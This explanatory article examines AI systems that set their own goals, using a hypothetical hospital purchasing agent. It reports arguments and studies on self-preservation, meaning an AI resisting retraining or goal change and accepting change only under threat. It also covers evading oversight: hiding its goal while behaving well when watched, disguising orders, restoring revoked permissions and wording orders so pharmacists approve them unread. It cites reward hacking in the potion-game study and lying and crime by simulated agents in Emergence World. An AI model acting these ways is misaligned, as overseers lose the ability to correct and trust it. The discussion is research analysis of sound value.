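# AI systems that set their own goals: how they could cause harm, and how this differs from bias and misuse

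## What it means for an AI system to set its own goals

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems work towards goals that people have given them. A navigation program, for example, looks for the quickest route because its developers built it to do that and a driver typed in an address. Some researchers worry about systems that act on goals no person gave them and that people may then be unable to correct. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the prospect of machines escaping human control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and recent gains in AI capabilities have revived the worry. Bias and misuse are more familiar concerns, and neither requires a system to have a goal of its own. Bias means that a system treats people or groups unfairly,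 often because of its data or design, while misuse means that a person deliberately uses a system to do harm.

Writers on the subject mean several things by "setting a goal". The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case where a hospital installs an AI system that can read the stock records, forecast demand and place orders with suppliers. The managers tell it to keep the hospital from running out of medicines.

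### Agents, goals and control

The hospital's system is an agent because it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human input at each step. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig uses a looser definition, which covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) require software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning that it works out its own steps in surroundings it cannot fully predict.

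A goal is an outcome that the agent's actions aim to bring about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Including sets matters because many different states can satisfy the same goal. For example, thousands of arrangements of shelves, budgets and contracts fit the goal "No ward runs out of any medicine", including some that the hospital's managers would hate.

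A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. If unbroken supply is the hospital agent's final goal, then a contract with a second supplier is an instrumental one. The managers see it differently. For them supply is itself a means, since what they want is patients who get treatment. An agent can therefore hold as final something that its owners value only as a step, and serve the step at the expense of what lies behind it. (Whether a machine could ever change its final goals is a matter of philosophical dispute.)

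The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the review's previous edition, cautions that researchers do not yet understand AI systems' goals well and cannot observe them directly in general-purpose models. Mitchell and colleagues' paper adds that AI agents are not known to have the beliefs and desires with which philosophers usually explain action. Saying that an agent has a goal is best understood as a claim about its behaviour, namely that it would keep steering towards the same outcome if circumstances changed. Such claims can be wrong because different goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent that aims to supply patients and one that aims to keep shelves full may place identical orders for months.

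Human control is people's ability to direct a system, correct it and stop it. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a similar test: whether humans can "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes kinds of control using a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, the system follows orders to the letter, so the hospital agent might buy ten years' stock of everything. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to the order and skips drugs that doctors no longer use. Under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the managers probably want. Under delegated control, it acts on what it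 expects them to approve, without waiting for a command.

Each step along this scheme removes some mistakes that come from taking instructions too literally, but makes the system harder to predict. Yampolskiy regards full delegation as already a loss of control, because the system would then be pursuing goals by itself. The difficulty arises even before full delegation, since an agent that interprets its instructions is filling in part of the goal, and there is no sharp line between interpreting a goal and choosing one.

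### Two senses of autonomy

The word "autonomous" obscures the most important distinction, which is between pursuing a goal independently and choosing the goal. Engineers generally use the word for systems that work without step-by-step supervision. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reports that NASA defines autonomy as the ability to function independently to achieve goals. A Mars rover that finds its own way round a rock is autonomous in this sense, even though mission scientists decide where it is going. Philosophers use the word for the ability to choose one's own goals, which is closer to its Greek root, meaning "giving oneself the law".

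Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in another sense, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) finds widespread in writing on agents. In this sense, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own observation and learning. If the hospital agent learns from its records that demand for antibiotics rises every January, it becomes more autonomous, but its goal stays the same.

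Some definitions combine freedom from outside control with the ability to generate goals. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied a single property, self-directedness, that covered both. That may suit a study of how people assign blame, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether a system that works unsupervised is also likely to work towards something unexpected.

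### Three scales

The scale in Adewumi and colleagues' paper comes from Zeigler's 1990 work on intelligent control. At the first level, a system achieves objectives that others have set. The hospital agent at this level reorders a medicine whenever stock falls below a number the pharmacists chose. At the second level, the system also adapts to changes in its environment. If a factory closes, the agent finds another supplier and starts ordering earlier. At the third level, the system develops its own objectives. For example, the agent might come to treat keeping the shelves full as a goal in itself, though nobody asked it to. That goal would conflict with the hospital's purpose, because filling prescriptions reduces stock.

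Mitchell and colleagues' scale grades programs by how much of their course the AI model determines and how much human developers fixed in advance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead grades agents by the role left to the user.

| Step, lowest first | Zeigler: objectives | Mitchell and colleagues: what the model determines | Feng and colleagues: the user's role |
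|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Achieves set objectives | Nothing in the program's course | Operator, who does the planning |
| 2 | Adapts to change | Which of several ready-made paths to take | Collaborator, who shares the work |
| 3 | Develops its own objectives | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Consultant, who gives feedback |
| 4 | | Whether to go on, and what to do next | Approver, who clears obstacles and signs off |
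| 5 | | New code, which the system writes and runs | Observer, who has only an off-switch |

Levels in the same row are not equivalent. The top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale is a system that can write and run its own code beyond preset limits. They argue against building such systems because that freedom could let one override human control. But their example line of code for this level generates a program from the user's request and then runs it. The goal still comes from the user, so a system can reach the top of this scale without getting past Zeigler's second level.

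Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. They illustrate this with an agent that has the same model and tools, including code execution, at all five levels of autonomy. At each level, the user asks for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the highest, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its activity logs or shut it down. The levels differ in when the developers made the agent stop and ask. The paper's definition of a user includes other AI agents, so an agent that consults its user at every turn may not be consulting a human.

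Two versions of the hospital agent show how differently the two scales can rate an agent. The first reorders stock at fixed thresholds with nobody watching. It does no more than Zeigler's first level requires, but it sits near the top of the user-role scale because it needs no user. The second has adopted the goal of keeping shelves full, and a pharmacist must approve every order. That puts it at Zeigler's third level but at most the fourth level of Feng and colleagues' user-role scale. The approval requirement limits what the second agent can do, so it looks safer if judged by supervision alone. However, the pharmacist will reject only orders they recognise as wrong, and an order for extra stock looks prudent. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem at the fourth level.

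The meaning of "fully autonomous" therefore depends on who is using the phrase. For Adewumi and colleagues, it requires both Zeigler's third level and the absence of responsible human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues mean unrestricted code, and Feng and colleagues mean that the user cannot intervene except by switching the system off. Of the three scales, only Zeigler's directly addresses where a goal comes from, and its levels are coarse. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) divides goal formation into finer steps. The lower steps run from carrying out a single prompted task, through splitting an assigned goal into sub-tasks, to adjusting sub-goals along the way. At the fourth step, a system pursues long-term objectives independently of its users' prompts, and at the fifth it defines its own core purpose and overrides assigned tasks that conflict with it. A system at the fourth step could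 therefore have its own objectives and still carry out the tasks it is assigned.

### Where a self-set goal comes from

A self-set goal is any goal that no person gave the system. The hospital agent could acquire the goal of keeping shelves full in three ways. Its developers may have built it to choose its own objectives, in which case they can remove that freedom. It may have adopted the goal as a step in its task, because a large reserve protects against shortages; it should then drop the goal if the managers secure supply in some other way. Or it may have learned the goal in training without anyone intending it, perhaps because the developers scored it on stock counts when they cared about patients. This last case is harder to deal with because nobody may know there is anything to look for. Someone who watched only the agent's orders might be unable to tell how it acquired the goal.

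AI systems commonly form goals as steps in a task. Mitchell and colleagues observe that today's agents typically break a goal into sub-tasks and carry out each one without direct human intervention. An agent can do this without reaching Zeigler's third level, and most of the resulting goals are mundane, such as booking a delivery slot. Having goals that nobody gave it is therefore not in itself cause for alarm about a system. The concern depends on which goals they are and whether they continue to serve the task.

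Objectives that a system generates for itself, with no task behind them, are much rarer. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes current systems as mostly reactive, driven by prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions (the scores used in training). This description concerns where goals come from, so a system can fit it and still be skilled or independent. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, points to existing agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. These agents are highly autonomous in the engineer's sense, but that does not establish whether anyone gave them the goal.

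### Losing control

If the pharmacists notice that the agent is hoarding and can reset it, the harm to the hospital is mostly a month of extra spending. The more serious concern is that people could be unable to correct the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition used the milder phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Both editions treat such scenarios as hypotheses about future systems.

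Both also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, the system works against human control. The hospital agent might disguise its orders in the accounts, or restore its own purchasing rights after a pharmacist has revoked them. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions and gradually lose the ability to oversee them. Uuk and colleagues name competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems as causes. For example, the hospital agent could perform well for six years without resisting anyone, while the purchasing staff retire and nobody remains who can judge whether an order is sensible.

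Passive loss of control does not require a self-set goal, since it can occur when an agent faithfully pursues its assigned goal. Active loss of control does not strictly require one either, since a person could instruct a system to resist control. Uuk and colleagues also note that sufficient safety measures might keep a system under control even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its developers or users intend.

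Published definitions of loss of control also differ in whose control must be lost. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, control is lost when the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. This may be called local loss of control. For example, the pharmacists cannot stop the hospital agent, but the bank can freeze its account and the company that hosts the software can switch it off. Loss of control is general when nobody can take such steps, as the Safety Report's definition requires. The definitions themselves do not use the words "local" and "general". Chin and colleagues make the underlying point that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level.

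Whether an event counts as loss of control depends on the definition used. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, treats it as a matter of degree, so a chatbot that gets around one of its safeguards technically qualifies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's wording because it excludes such cases and keeps the focus on catastrophes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed the definitions in use and found no consensus. Experts looking at the same events can therefore disagree about whether loss of control has ever happened, and each can be right under their own definition.

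The two distinctions also combine, and a local loss can become general without any system changing its behaviour. A hospital whose staff no longer know how to buy medicines can hire people from a nearby hospital who do, but not if every hospital has handed the job to an AI agent and let its purchasing staff go.

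## Whether a machine can change its final goals

How hard the hospital agent would be to correct depends partly on how it would respond to a new goal. Suppose its final goal is to minimize medicine shortages, and the managers now want it to cut costs instead. Several well-known writers on AI risk have argued that a rational agent would resist such a change and would almost never choose one for itself. Critics reply that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous could also rethink its goals. Both sides rely on philosophical argument rather than experiments.

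### Why a rational agent would keep its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote that he expects advanced AI systems to protect their goals unless designers explicitly counteract this tendency. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot that values only winning chess games. It would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because playing checkers would take time away from chess.

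The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to work towards them in the future if it still has them then. He calls this "goal-content integrity". According to *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, made the argument as early as 2001. A post by erratio on the online forum LessWrong gives a human version, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him. He refuses it because he does not want his future self to do things that his present self rejects.

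The same reasoning applies to the hospital agent. Suppose it forecasts 2 shortages a year if it keeps its goal and 9 if it switches to cutting costs. When it makes the choice, its only standard for comparing these futures is the number of shortages, so it refuses to switch. The switch might save the hospital £3 million a year, but the agent gives that no weight because it does not have the goal of cutting costs.

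Decision theorists would write this with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Let U be the agent's current utility function and U′ the proposed one. The agent switches only if E[U | switch] is greater than E[U | keep], where E is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. If each shortage counts as −1, switching scores −9 and keeping scores −2, so the agent keeps U. The score that switching would get under U′ does not enter the comparison, however high it is.

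Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, because an agent routinely revises its instrumental goals as it learns. He also considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival for software, which can be copied. The hospital agent might therefore accept deletion if an equally capable replacement had the same goal, but resist a small edit that changed its goal and left it running.

### What the argument assumes

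The argument depends on the agent having a stable utility function. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a reason to expect this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep spending money travelling in a circle without getting anywhere better. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that does not behave as if it maximises some expected utility can suffer such losses. Omohundro infers that a system able to improve itself would remove these weaknesses.

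The inference drawn from the theorem is less certain than the theorem itself. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument on LessWrong, objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become a maximiser. Bostrom similarly concedes that, although a clever bookmaker could exploit an agent's inconsistent beliefs, an agent that never expects to meet one may lose little by leaving those beliefs uncorrected.

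What the utility function measures also matters. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* limits its claims to future systems whose utility functions value states of the world. It excludes the reinforcement learners of its time, which aim only to maximise a reward signal and might tamper with that signal instead.

Finally, the argument assumes that a change of goal affects nothing else the agent values. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, and let others see it, to deter attacks. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that partners will trust it. Omohundro suggests that a poor system could accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would prefer a partial change of goals to destruction. Less commonly, an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such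 as becoming compassionate, or might delete part of a utility function that takes too many resources to store.

A threat can reverse the hospital agent's decision without changing the standard it uses. Suppose that if the agent keeps its goal, the managers will shut it down with probability p, and their inexperienced staff would then have 14 shortages a year. Keeping the goal leads to an expected 2(1 − p) + 14p = 2 + 12p shortages, while switching removes the threat and leads to 9. The agent should switch once p exceeds 7/12, or about 58 per cent. If the managers would settle for a compromise goal that leads to 4 shortages, the agent should accept it once p exceeds 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The best compromise for the agent is the smallest change to its old goal that the managers would accept.

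The agent could behave as the hospital's managers wish without changing its goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that a real change benefits the agent only if others can at least partly observe its utility function. If the managers cannot inspect its goal, the agent may do better to keep it and order cheaply while they are watching.

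Miller and colleagues also argue that the pressure on an agent to change its goal depends on its surroundings. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no need to please anyone. One that faces a few powerful rivals will probably make some changes, and one in fierce competition with its equals might give up almost all of its original goal to survive. People are therefore most likely to win concessions while they are strong enough to threaten the system, and the concessions may not last. In the paper's opening story, to avoid being switched off, an AI system has adopted human welfare as a goal. It later searches its own code for any mechanism its earlier self may have hidden there to restore the old goal.

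### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig, a philosopher, calls the case for fixed goals "the finality argument" and rejects it. He begins with two objections that he finds inconclusive. One is that people sometimes change their deepest aims, but defenders of the argument can answer that evolution never gave people a well-defined final goal. The other is that willingness to reconsider one's goals seems to be a sign of intelligence, but that may be true only of human intelligence.

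Totschnig himself objects to the assumption that an agent's beliefs about the world are separate from its final goals. An agent has to use its beliefs to interpret its goal, so the goal's meaning can shift as the agent learns. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI system that turns the entire universe into paper clips. Totschnig takes up the philosopher Steve Petersen's question of whether an object still counts as a paper clip when no paper remains and nobody is left to use it. A system that decided such objects were not paper clips would have a reason to stop making them. Totschnig thinks more precise wording would not settle such questions for good, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong.

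The hospital agent could face a more ordinary version of this problem. Suppose its goal refers to shortages of "essential medicines", and it learns that one drug on the managers' list does not work. It could keep buying the drug because the managers called it essential, or stop on the grounds that they would not have listed it had they known. Both choices are faithful to the instruction in some sense.

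Defenders can reply that the goal itself has not changed. Bostrom notes that an agent whose picture of the world changes may translate its old goal into the new terms. Totschnig answers that nobody can predict how a superhuman system would come to understand the world, so for practical purposes it would be deciding its own goal. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as changing a goal. People relying on the agent need to know how much its behaviour would change, and neither argument gives a way to estimate that.

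Totschnig also argues that an AI system with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal's validity depends on some value the goal serves, and it would adopt only goals supported by values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's will, but Totschnig expects a general AI system to revise its original goal in any of these cases.

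He considers this argument incontrovertible, but it also needs the premise that an agent will stop pursuing a goal once it finds no justification for it. Bostrom had already questioned that premise, citing David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. He adds that even if Hume was wrong, a system could be excellent at prediction and planning and still lack whatever faculty makes moral facts motivating. On that view, the hospital agent could correctly explain why patients matter more than stock levels and still keep filling shelves. Bostrom's argument shows that such a mind is possible in principle, not that developers are likely to build one.

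Each side can accuse the other of projecting something familiar onto future AI. Bostrom warns against expecting human motives in machines, while Totschnig thinks that those who believe in fixed goals picture future AI as a more powerful version of today's machines. The research ethicist Segerdahl (2022) questions whether it is meaningful to look for the right human self-image to project onto future AI.

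### Goals without maximisation

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a commentary on Totschnig's paper, the computer scientist Louise Dennis distinguishes goals from utility functions. A utility function gives a quantity to maximise, whereas a goal in AI planning is usually a state of affairs that the system either achieves or does not. Such a goal would be "enough paper clips" rather than as many as possible.

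This difference can change the hospital agent's decision. If its goal is to have no more than ten shortages a year, then 2 and 9 are both acceptable, so its goal gives it no reason to refuse the switch. Dennis notes that real systems may also settle for a good-enough action because finding the best one takes too long, or prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected score. She argues that the case for fixed goals begins to weaken once agents stop choosing strictly by expected utility.

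She also questions the assumption that an agent can foresee the effects of changing itself. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so even a strict maximiser could change its utility function by mistake. The hospital agent might install a forecasting update that it expects to reduce shortages from 2 to 1, unaware that the update also makes it score orders by price. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is about what an agent would knowingly choose, so such a mistake would not refute it.

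Dennis disagrees with Totschnig too. She describes a system that selects and drops goals according to a fixed utility function. A hospital agent built this way might fill shelves during an epidemic and cut waste afterwards, always for the sake of patients. Totschnig would probably deny that it was fully autonomous, since its highest goal never changes, but Dennis doubts the distinction is so clear. To most observers, the system would appear to choose its own goals.

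### Systems that are trained, not programmed

The original arguments fit today's AI agents poorly, because an agent built on a large language model usually has no line of code that specifies its final goal. Instead, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well in training.

This weakens one of the replies to Totschnig. Defenders of fixed goals say that humans change their goals because of our untidy evolutionary origins, and that engineers can program machines properly. Nobody programs a trained model's goals in that way, so in this respect it may be more like a person than like Omohundro's chess robot. If the hospital agent prioritises supply or savings depending on how someone words a request, it has no single standard by which to reject a change to its goals. In his talk, Omohundro allowed that early systems might hold their goals only implicitly, and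 predicted that a system able to modify itself would try to make them explicit. His prediction assumes that the system's goals are already consistent enough to write down.

Developers can also change a system's goal through training, without the system's agreement. The argument for fixed goals is consistent with this, but it implies that a system with enough foresight and some means of interfering would have a reason to obstruct the retraining.

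Totschnig's view needs updating as well. He argued that existing machines had fixed goals because their understanding was narrow. A self-driving car, for example, cannot learn anything outside road traffic that might cast doubt on its purpose. Language models, however, learn from text on almost every subject, including ethics, and can argue competently that an assigned goal is a bad one. This ability does not show that such an argument would change what they do.

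Haidemariam (2026) claims in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* that agentic AI systems can already represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. But a system with a fixed final goal could still have some of the abilities the paper cites, such as generating sub-tasks and criticising its own output.

Researchers could help to separate the two accounts by letting an agent edit its own goal and varying the reason they give it for doing so. If the agent refused a plain request and a sound moral argument but gave in to a credible threat, that would fit Omohundro and Bostrom's account. If a sound argument persuaded it and a bad one did not, that would favour Totschnig's. If its choice depended mainly on the wording, it probably had no stable final goal. The researchers would also need to check that its later behaviour matched the goal it claimed to have adopted.

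### What this means for harm

If final goals are fixed, much of the danger comes from getting the first one wrong. If managers asked for full shelves when they wanted treated patients, the agent could understand their mistake and still have no reason to help correct it. Months of good behaviour would not rule this out, because, as Bostrom warns, an agent may cooperate only as long as cooperation serves its goal. A well-chosen goal would also last, which is why defenders of the argument put so much effort into getting the first one right.

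If a system's final goals can change, specifying them well at the start does not guarantee that they will stay good. Totschnig concludes that people need not fear a paper-clip maximiser, but also cannot hope to keep a superhuman system under control. The first claim is too strong, because an agent could do great damage before it revised a bad goal, and his argument does not guarantee that the new goal would be any better for people. Dennis suggests that designers could instead impose values that the system cannot alter and let it choose goals within them. They would still have to specify those values accurately.

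The precautions also differ, because people need to find mistakes in fixed goals before the agent can obstruct a correction, whereas they have to keep checking changeable goals for as long as the agent runs. The hospital might need to do both, since an agent that refused an open request to cut costs could still gradually change its understanding of what counts as a shortage.

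## Systems designed to choose their own goals

Some researchers build AI systems that choose their own goals. An engineer worried about an agent acquiring the wrong goal could instead try to give it no choice.

One reason to design systems that choose their own goals is that people cannot always supervise a machine. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover that had to get a new goal from Earth after every unexpected event would spend much of its time waiting. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) name mines and nuclear power plants as other places where robots may have to adapt on the spot.

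Choosing goals can also help a system explore. A robot arm rewarded only for stacking ten blocks will almost never succeed by luck, so it has little to learn from. If it can set smaller goals, such as touching or lifting a block, it can learn something from most attempts. Researchers interested in open-ended learning want systems to choose more of their own goals, because nobody can list in advance every skill that a household robot, for example, will need.

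### Reacting to surprises

Goal-driven autonomy is a design for agents whose plans may stop making sense halfway through. Such an agent predicts what it should observe if its plan is working, and reconsiders its goals when the prediction fails.

Suppose the hospital agent is trying to reduce the amount of medicine that expires unused, and expects the wards to use 40 doses of one antibiotic a day. It notices that they are using 70 and looks for an explanation, which could be an outbreak, a change in prescribing or a clerk who enters every dose twice. An outbreak fits the other records best, so the agent forms a new goal of holding two weeks' extra supply. Preventing shortages has a higher priority than reducing waste, so it suspends the old goal and starts ordering.

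No person told the agent to build up a reserve of antibiotics, which makes this a self-set goal. The agent's designers still have a lot of influence. In the simplest versions, they write the priorities and the rules that link each explanation to a goal. The explanation is a weak point because, if a clerk was in fact entering doses twice, the agent could carry out every later step correctly and still fill the store with antibiotics that nobody needs. A pharmacist reviewing the order would have to check the reason for it too.

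### Practising whatever improves fastest

Other agents are designed to set their own goals. Researchers call them "autotelic", from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". According to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), early work on curiosity gave agents extra reward for finding something new or surprising. Designers later built agents that propose their own goals and favour the ones they are making progress on.

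An agent of this kind picks a goal, attempts it and records whether it succeeded. After enough attempts, it compares its recent success rate with its earlier one. The difference is its learning progress on that goal, and the agent picks goals with more progress more often. In a simple version, the probability of choosing goal i is its share of the total:

P(i) = LPᵢ / (LP₁ + LP₂ + … + LPₙ)

Suppose the hospital agent practises three tasks in a simulator. Its success rate rises from 0.95 to 0.96 for routine reordering and from 0.30 to 0.50 for packing delivery crates without gaps, but stays at 0.02 for finding substitutes for drugs in worldwide shortage. Its learning progress on the three tasks is therefore 0.01, 0.20 and 0. Because the agent chooses tasks in proportion to learning progress, it practises crate-packing about 95 per cent of the time (0.20/0.21) and reordering the other 5 per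 cent. It never practises finding substitutes, although that may be the skill the hospital needs most.

The formula doesn't include how much a goal matters to people. Designers could multiply each goal's progress by a weight for its importance, but this would not help with the substitutes, because their progress is zero and any weight times zero is zero. Designers could also make the agent choose goals at random a tenth of the time. It would then spend about 3 per cent of its practice on substitutes and might eventually make some progress on them.

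One reassuring feature of the rule is that the agent stops choosing crate-packing once it has mastered the task and no longer improves, whereas Bostrom's paper-clip maximiser would never stop making paper clips. But the agent could also move on to a more harmful goal. Suppose it starts learning to word its orders so that the pharmacist approves them without reading them, and its success rate rises from 0.10 to 0.40. That goal would now get 0.30/0.51 of its practice, or about 59 per cent. Designers can remove such a goal from the list only if they have anticipated it.

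### Asking a language model what to pursue

Learning progress does not show whether a skill is worth having. Some researchers have therefore used language models to suggest goals, on the theory that these models have learned from human writing what people find interesting. Molinaro and colleagues compared five models with 175 people to test a related assumption, that models choose goals much as people do.

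The task was a potion-brewing game. In each round, the player chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The game showed whether the guess was right. After a short practice, players had 144 rounds to pursue any potion they liked, and then took a test on every recipe. The human players had not known about the test and earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely their own idea. Each model played a text version 50 times.

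| Player | Correct recipes while choosing freely | Correct recipes in the test | Rounds repeating the previous goal | Rounds spent on two-ingredient potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 62% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 63% |

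GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept brewing it. Its median test score was 17 per cent, the score of a player who knows one recipe out of six. People tended to spread their efforts and then practise what they had learned. An agent driven by learning progress would also have moved on from a potion it had mastered, so letting GPT-5 choose the goals would have produced nearly the opposite behaviour.

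Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices are harder to explain. In all 50 runs its favourite potion was the first on the list, and it usually kept choosing that potion without finding the recipe. When the experimenters replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, its success rate while choosing freely rose from 7 to 45 per cent. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, also chose differently from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were the most like people's, but still less varied.

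Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to collect positive feedback. That may be too harsh, because repeating a known recipe is a mistake only if the aim is to learn all six, and a player could reasonably think the aim is to brew potions successfully. Encouraging GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its success rate to 99 per cent when it chose goals freely, but it still repeated its previous goal 98 per cent of the time.

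The overall conclusions held when GPT-5.4, a newer model, played the same on-screen version as the people, though other newer models might choose differently. The experiment is good evidence that language models are not a reliable substitute for human judgement about what to pursue. It is weaker evidence about whether they would set goals unprompted, because the game required a choice in every round and supplied the options.

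### Fifteen days in simulated towns

The company Emergence AI gave its agents far more freedom. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten AI residents, that ran for 15 days. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth had residents controlled by a mixture of the four. The residents could use more than 120 tools to move around, talk, publish, vote, trade and commit crimes. They constantly lost energy and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and residents could either steal these or earn them by presenting their achievements to the others for a vote.

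The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's web account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and cover punches, thefts and arson. The paper gives a lower count of 237 for the mixed town. The last column shows how many deceptive messages the researchers could confirm against the simulation's records.

| Model in control | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Confirmed deceptive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
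| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The Grok town died out in about four days. The GPT-5-mini residents were peaceful but failed to do what they needed to survive, and all were dead within a week. In the Claude town, residents passed law after law and committed no crimes, yet they told the most confirmed lies. Typically, a resident announced that it had no credits and was about to shut down while its account still held some. (The researchers counted a lie sent to five residents as five messages.)

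Agents' behaviour also depended on which other agents lived in their town. A Claude-controlled resident called Kade committed no violations in the Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini-controlled resident called Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice, and Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it. By contrast, violations by Grok agents fell from 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed one.

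The differences between towns are striking because the rules, roles and starting conditions were the same. The results can't be used to rank the companies' best models, since Akkil and colleagues used cheaper versions and reported one representative run per town. However, they ran each town several times and say that the broad pattern held.

### What a menu of actions can show

The residents had extensive instructions, so these results don't show what AI systems do without direction. Each role came with a "north star", such as building an economy that makes inaction expensive, and all residents shared the "ultimate goal" of living, exploring and thriving. The conflict mediator's instructions were to create productive conflict, including through physical confrontations. The general instructions described violence as criminal, but also listed punching and intimidating others as ways to gain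 influence.

Some behaviour that appears spontaneous is less surprising given the residents' assigned roles and instructions. Emergence AI highlights a resident called Mira, which began testing whether its public posts could manipulate the human operators. Mira's assigned role was to run social experiments on other residents, so experimenting on the operators was a small extension of that role. The residents' instructions also included a warning that they would die without energy, so their efforts to stay alive are not evidence that AI systems develop a desire to survive on their own.

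The tools limited what the residents could reveal about their goals. The designers had supplied a tool for arson, so residents could burn a building. No tool let them falsify the credit records, so those who claimed to have rewritten the records had not done so. Residents could add tools by writing code and winning a vote, but across all five towns they added only two, which they used nine times in total.

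A project in the mixed town comes closer to a self-set goal. Residents proposed creating a new resident called Lux, and the survivors then prepared a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux. None of their role descriptions included this work. The simulation's administrator, also an AI system, marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. However, the residents used a procedure the designers had provided, and they may have been serving their assigned goal of helping the town thrive.

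The towns therefore show how different models turn the same broad goals into specific ones, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would form a final goal of its own. Researchers could investigate that by rerunning the towns without the north stars, or with the north stars swapped between residents, and seeing which projects the residents still pursued.

### How general the ability is

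*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey of the limits of current AI systems, concludes that goal formulation is still largely domain-specific. Existing methods can find useful sub-goals from patterns or anomalies in an agent's past behaviour, or break a large goal into steps. According to the survey, they lack the internal drives needed for open-ended exploration.

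The point about drives needs qualifying, because learning progress is such a drive and designers have built it into autotelic agents. The point about domains is more persuasive, since an agent's ability to choose between potions does not show that it could decide what to learn in a hospital. Similar caution applies to AutoGPT, which Haidemariam cites as an example of agentic AI. The program uses a language model to plan its own work, but a user types in the initial goal, so its planning is mostly evidence of skill at forming sub-goals.

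### Keeping control of open-ended systems

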